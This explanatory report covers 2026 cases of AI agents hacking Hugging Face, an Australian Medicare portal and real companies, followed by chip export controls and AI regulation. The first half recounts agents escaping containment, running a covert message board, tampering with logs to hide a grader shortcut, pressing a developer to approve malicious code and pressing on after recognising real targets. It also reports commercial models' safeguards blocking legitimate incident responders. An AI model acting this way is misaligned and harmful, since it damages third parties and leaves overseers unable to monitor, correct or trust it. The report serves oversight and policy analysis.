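During 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that their developers did not intend them to access. Like medical case reports, accounts of these incidents describe real events but have no comparison group. A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. It is also weak evidence about causes, because nobody knows what the agents would have done with less time or better supervision.

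### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It intended many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May one agent left a note for others in a service for installing software, and agents gradually turned the service into a message board. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet.

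An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later ran the security response didn't realise a message board existed. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which erased the board as a side effect, and OpenAI restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had built another board.

One of the tests was ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. On 11 July agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually did so on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outside investigators counted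 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from an AI system that sorts security alerts. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led staff to investigate. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, they traced it to OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

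OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, given in July, was incomplete: it said that the models had been after the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce the hidden code for any task. But agents had read online that the grader also checked how a model had obtained the code, so they put most of their effort into disguising the shortcut, partly by tampering with the logs of their actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how the code was obtained, so the operation did not improve their scores.

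Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on Hugging Face, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Copies of one model did most of the attacking, so briefly watching a single copy could have misled an observer about what the group would do.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI and covered events up to 13 July. Most of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster happened after that date, so the main account of it comes from the company.

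OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no one directed. It also blamed itself for failing to act on early signs and for running the tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere.

Hugging Face drew a different lesson from its own response, which was that restrictions meant to stop criminals can also slow down their victims. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This supports the argument that defenders need access to capable models too.

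### Medicare and other government sites

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. On 19 June, while researching medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patients' records.

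OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email, and 92 days after the break-in itself. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had a record of it, and another 29 before the company told anyone in Australia. OpenAI has apologised (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

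The Medicare case did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is more worrying in one respect, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It was doing a mundane research task and broke in when it met an obstacle. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given a hacking task, as part of ExploitGym, and hacked the wrong target. However, the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

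Other contacts with government sites were much milder. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the information was public and that OpenAI found no sign of a compromise at the SEC. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a simple, unsuccessful hack on an Education Department site. It also saw suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. A count of "AI incidents on government websites" would give reading a public page the same weight as breaking into Medicare's portal.

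### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations during hacking exercises. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, which it disclosed on 9 September. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

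The models in the first three incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with its fictional target, recognised that the company was real and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

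In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had reason to think it was in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. It now thinks the models recklessly kept pursuing their tasks when this could cause harm, and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had altered their logs, and hundreds of them had coordinated.

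Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped in its original run, which looked encouraging, but it continued its attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck. These experiments provide some of the comparison that a case report lacks, and they made two of the three original cases look worse.

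Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 percent may overstate how often they would attack a real target.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the model created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code, but the developer refused.

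Meta said that one of its models, told to hack a fictional company, broke into a real company whose website used the same name. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests.

### How the break-ins came to light

| Break-in | Date in 2026 | Who found it | Time until the developer knew |
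|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, searching old records | About seven months |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, searching old records | About three months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, searching old records | Up to 54 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Nine days |

Hugging Face is the only victim in this table known to have noticed the attack by itself. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the attacks. Most of these cases are therefore public because a developer kept detailed records, searched them and chose to publish the results. A developer that didn't search would have had nothing to disclose. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, as saying that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover such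 events.

The search also distorts the apparent trend. Disclosures jumped after July, but some of the break-ins they described were months old. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden rise in misbehaviour in the summer of 2026, but much of that rise would be due to increased searching.

The disclosures also don't give a reliable incident rate. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But many of those runs may never have found a usable route to the internet, and break-ins could have been far more common among the runs that did. The initial search also missed the records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring about its own models, but it isn't evidence about the models of companies that have searched less.

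### Attacks by people using AI

When a criminal uses AI to break into a company, the model may be doing what its user wants. Such attacks are evidence of how capable AI tools are and who can get them, but not of whether AI agents disobey the people in charge of them.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

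Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Investigators suspect AI in many of the cases, but the increase can't be credited entirely to AI, because the figure counts all reported breaches, whether or not AI was involved, and one break-in at a shared supplier can generate reports from many of its customers.

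These attacks fit Helen Toner's point that AI capabilities soon become cheap. She recommends strengthening defences before that happens. The British finding supports this advice, since the defences that would have worked already exist. It also shows that her advice is hard to follow, because thousands of organisations had not put those defences in place before the attacks.

### The outages of November

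Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Many people suspected AI after a summer of stories about rogue agents, but Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

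Large computer systems failed regularly before AI, and several will sometimes fail in the same week by chance. People notice these clusters and forget the weeks without failures. But AI did play an indirect part in at least one case. Organisations are hurrying to fix flaws that AI has found, and a rushed fix can break the system it is meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage. Recording that outage in an incident database simply as "caused by AI" would wrongly suggest an attack rather than a rushed repair.

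### Strong agents and careless owners

Kapoor and Narayanan noted that AI safety researchers and security professionals disagree about the Hugging Face case. As with the other break-ins, the disagreement is over whether AI is now strong enough to escape human control or whether careless setup and ordinary security failures explain the harm.

Several facts support the safety researchers. OpenAI's agents left a closed environment through previously unknown flaws, and rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. Some agents wrote that they were probably exceeding their permission, but continued. The Medicare agent had no instructions to hack, and an accidental internet connection could not explain what happened in the British test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the attack was a misaligned AI going rogue, and that any milder description misses the point.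 Cotra, who helped investigate it, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last.

The security professionals can point to many lapses. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Claude used an open connection and got into companies through weak passwords and similar basic faults. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos says the Hugging Face case is more about containment than about the attacker, and argues that long-established security basics still determine the outcome.

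Both companies have moved towards the safety researchers' view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. The companies' change of mind deserves weight because they have the fullest records. But it also partly serves their interests, since a story about a powerful model is less embarrassing than one about a test nobody was monitoring.

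The two explanations, carelessness and the agents' ability, are compatible because a break-in needs both an agent that attempts it and a barrier that fails. Carelessness explains why the attack on Hugging Face happened when and where it did, but the carelessness mattered because the agents were capable. A chatbot from 2023 left in the same environment would probably have achieved nothing.

Even a hundredfold improvement in behaviour may not prevent every attempted attack when there are many agents. Suppose half of them would attempt an attack under test conditions, and better instructions reduce that to one in 200. Among 1,200 agents, about six would still try. If each acted independently, the chance that none would try would be about 0.2 percent. A shared message board increases the risk because it makes one agent's discovery available to all the others. Barriers and monitoring therefore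 remain necessary however well the average agent behaves.

Gary Marcus's position shows that someone can doubt that AI is generally intelligent and still take these incidents seriously. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he argued that the immediate danger came from mediocre AI with many users and wide access to the world. The agents of 2026 were far better than mediocre at hacking, but their judgement was often poor. For example, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

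The loss of control was also temporary. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, and it later deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the attack. The agents had got into other people's computers, but they still needed OpenAI's computers to keep running. The incident is strong evidence that a company can lose control of its agents for more than a week without knowing it, and much weaker evidence that it could lose control permanently.

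If agents with all their usual safeguards broke into a system from a properly sealed environment, the incident would be harder to blame on carelessness. If more capable agents worked under close monitoring for a year without serious incidents, that would suggest better security had mostly solved the problem. But a year without known incidents would be good evidence only if companies kept searching their records, because Anthropic's earliest known break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

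## Governments' hold on chips, power and the spread of models

The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers to run. Governments can exploit the same dependence on a larger scale, because nobody can train or run a model without chips and electricity. Chips come from a few factories, and data centres need land and a grid connection, so governments can control them more easily than algorithms and weights, which can be sent over the internet. The United States has used its position in the chip industry against China since 2022, and the results show roughly what this kind of control can achieve.

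### From tin droplets to data centres

Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips on the open market. AMD competes with it, and Google designs its own chips with Broadcom. They rely on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the stacks of fast memory that sit beside each processor.

TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. In each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. The tin turns into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and mirrors direct the light onto the silicon. One machine weighs more than 150 tonnes, costs well over $100 million and needs ASML's engineers to keep it working. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Chinese factories instead use older machines that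 expose each layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

Control gets harder further along the supply chain. A government can keep track of a few hundred EUV machines, but Nvidia sells millions of chips, and a smuggler can carry one in a suitcase. Chips become easy to notice again once a company runs many of them together. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes.

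### Four years of export rules

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched its best chip, the H100, in most arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

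A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. This made it poor for training, which depends heavily on arithmetic, but good for serving customers, because the speed of a running model often depends on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory.

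American policy on direct sales has since changed direction several times. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the much stronger H200 case by case. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the long-term trend as expansion, "albeit in fits and starts".

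In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which caused lasting confusion among companies about whether older guidance repeated in it still applied. On 31 May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap in enforcement, though Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap.

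Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced chips could also get round the controls by renting time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The rule also covers companies from other countries under US arms embargoes, and it applies wherever the data centre is.

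The same rule restores licence requirements for sales to China and several other groups of countries. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on, but exempts American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving those companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Many developers train with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast as eight-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations even at full speed, so the limit stops a Chinese company from renting a frontier-sized cluster. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a strong Chinese open-weight model from January 2026,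 took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At a realistic 40 percent of full speed, 760 H100s could do that in about seven months.

The limit is also weaker for running models than for training them. BIS counts data centres that share work as a single system, but a company could serve customers from separate sites that are each below the limit. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. That suggests the rule is having some effect, although some companies may just be waiting for lawyers to interpret it.

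### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because the trade is hidden. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is about a million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. That is ten times as many as a large frontier training run needs, though the chips are probably spread among many owners.

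Prosecutors have caught a small part of this. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or 0.5% of a million. Enforcement is also politically disputed. House Democrats want records of a chip-diversion investigation involving Nvidia and the Singapore company Megaspeed, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

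In the earlier game between two racing firms, the penalty must be very large if the chance of detection is low. A smuggler who expects to lose one shipment in 200 can treat the loss as a business expense unless the penalty includes prison.

### What the controls have bought

The distribution of computing power is the clearest sign that the controls have had an effect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The controls cannot account for the whole difference, since the United States also has the largest cloud companies and the most investment in AI. But Chinese companies have wanted more chips than they could get, so the controls very likely account for some of it.

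China's disadvantage in models is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the same index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. None had by 3 December, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days.

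Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity. In the October issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a score of 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The lag was at least a month shorter when GLM-5.3 was released, because it was already available by mid-September. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

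The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests on an earlier version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap between open and closed models on those with secret questions, which developers cannot train for.

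| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, model of June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
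| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months |

None of these figures isolates the effect of chip controls, because they compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon faces no export controls, so something other than a shortage of chips must explain its lag. Companies may also keep their best models private, so the true gap between American and Chinese laboratories could be larger or smaller than the public one.

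A gap in hacking ability can also reflect a developer's choices. Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Someone who saw only the model's lower score might wrongly attribute the gap to export controls.

American companies have received about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability threefold each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, that gap should put Chinese models about 22 months behind. The measured lag is much shorter, probably because Chinese companies learn from published research and other companies' models, and because American companies split their chips among several competitors and hundreds of millions of users.

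Those users are one reason a test of the best model understates the effect of the controls. A company needs relatively few chips to get a high score once, but a great many to run a million agents. The controls may therefore limit the amount of AI China can use more than the quality of its best model.

### Why limits on access wear off

Developers can use a model to train its competitors even if its weights stay secret. In a process called distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. A million answers of a thousand tokens each would cost $25,000 at a price of $25 per million tokens, a tiny fraction of the cost of building a frontier model. The company selling access can look for suspicious customers, but those customers can spread their questions over thousands of accounts. The imitator still needs a reasonably good model to start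 with, so distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it.

American agencies and companies have accused Chinese developers of relying on distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports Moonshot's reply that the leap in its K3 model came from original design work. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese progress is all copying, but we can't tell from it how much copying contributed, because Moonshot could have kept answers it collected earlier or got past the new defences.

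Publishing weights removes most of the remaining control. AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when asked again. The American rule of November 2026 also abolished the export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. That category would not have restricted weights published in China.

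Falling prices widen access further. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Prices fall fastest for new abilities, by 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows evenly between those points, a $1,000 job at the frontier would cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two. These prices are measured on benchmarks, and part of the early fall may come from companies cutting profit margins once competitors catch up.

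Criminals don't need to train models, so the cost of running them matters most. AISI found that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Running a capable model privately is getting cheaper too. By August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics chip could match the best models from a year or less earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and nobody can monitor a model running on a home computer.

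The most advanced training runs keep getting more expensive. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that their cost had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Meanwhile, better algorithms make it cheaper to train a model as good as an existing one. The table starts from $100 million for training and assumes that both rates continue.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
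| Running a given job | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |
| Training a model as good as today's best | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million |
| Training the best model of the time | $100 million | $240 million | $576 million |

Actual models fit the middle row of the table. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5 a score of 148 on its general index and GPT-5 a score of 150, even though Kimi took about an eleventh of the computing power to train and appeared less than six months later. The estimate of GPT-5's computing power is speculative, and neither model's figure includes failed experiments or the benefit of any distillation. But the comparison suggests that the table's threefold annual saving may be too low. A government that limits chips can therefore keep a rival from training the best model of the day for longer than it can keep the rival from matching an existing model.

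### Electricity and local consent

American companies have plenty of chips but are limited by electricity, a constraint nobody designed to control AI. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World, and the growth from then to 2030 would take the constant output of nearly 60 large nuclear reactors.

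Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and companies will not build all of them. Even so, Bogaart and colleagues find that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Electricity use can grow much more slowly than computing power because each generation of chips does more work per watt.

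Local residents can also refuse data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict them on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere, and that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

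These votes show that local government can stop a data centre from being built in the United States, which American export rules cannot do. They are weaker evidence of national opinion, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. A company can also move a rejected project to the next county, or generate its own power with gas turbines. Towns also have no say over whether the chips are used to run a medical research program or many hacking agents.

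Local refusals also work against the export controls in one respect, because they slow construction in the United States, while the controls are meant to slow it in China. If American companies build in Malaysia or Brazil instead, the November rule would exempt many of their chip shipments from the new country licences. The companies would still own the chips, but a foreign government would control the land and the electricity.

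### Delay and denial

Export controls delay a rival country's progress in AI but do not permanently deny it any particular ability. Even if a complete blockade froze the rival's stock of chips, better algorithms would eventually let it match today's best models. The blockade would still widen the gap between the two countries' best models, because only the leading country could keep adding chips.

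The value of a delay depends on how people use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and initially gave access only to trusted defenders. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 arrived within five months with similarly strong abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores of 165 for Mythos Preview and 160 for GLM-5.3 also put the two models fairly close.

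Finding flaws protects people only once they install the fixes. Bogaart and colleagues describe an isolated test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, although the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. If the cost of such attacks falls as fast as the cost of answering benchmark questions, the same attack will cost less than $100 in a year. Five months is enough time to deliver a browser update, but a hospital with old equipment may need much longer.

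Controls on chipmaking machines have come closest to blocking access completely. Like the enrichment plants that nuclear inspectors watch, the machines are few and hard to reproduce, and a stolen design is of little use without the right suppliers and engineers. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light, though it had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. If they are right, the controls will have been effective for about eleven years.

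## Governments' hold on AI companies through law, orders and agreements

A government needs laws, orders or agreements to tell an AI company how to test a model or when to stop. Export controls limit who can buy chips, but they don't set such rules for an American company that already owns 100,000 of them. The United States had few binding rules for frontier AI companies in 2026. That could mean the government is unable to control them or has chosen not to, and the best evidence of which is true comes from cases where officials tried.

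| Instrument | Binding? | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | When its main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | No | Nobody | None | Before release |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | No | Nobody | None | During training and use |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Mainly at release |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Mainly at release |
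| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Once a model is on the EU market |

The last column matters because a rule that applies only at release would not have covered the unreleased research models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

### Washington asks for cooperation

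Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI security hours before the ceremony planned for 21 May 2026. He thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026). On 2 June he quietly signed a lighter version, under which developers can volunteer their most advanced models for a national security review of up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft. The order also expressly rejects mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

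The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the process of choosing which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but feared that so much discretion would let the government punish companies it was quarrelling with (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Anthropic itself decided to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the year's best-known restriction on a release.

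In August the White House and the leading companies agreed on a more detailed framework, also voluntary. The government kept it private, which annoyed smaller AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company is following it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September, after the summer's break-ins. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. The company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee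 of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

The accord's terms go further than the June order because they cover training as well as release. But nobody outside a company can make it act on an auditor's findings. It is also hard to credit the accord with changes that companies had already begun. OpenAI, for example, had promised more isolated test environments and more monitoring in August. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

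### One objection in the Senate

On the day of the accord, a single senator blocked an attempt to quickly pass a bill that would have made government review mandatory. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent and that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Unanimous consent is a shortcut that any senator can refuse, and Warner's bill was only a few days old. The bill could still have gone through committee and a vote. Most bills then need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, as well as approval by the House and the president's signature.

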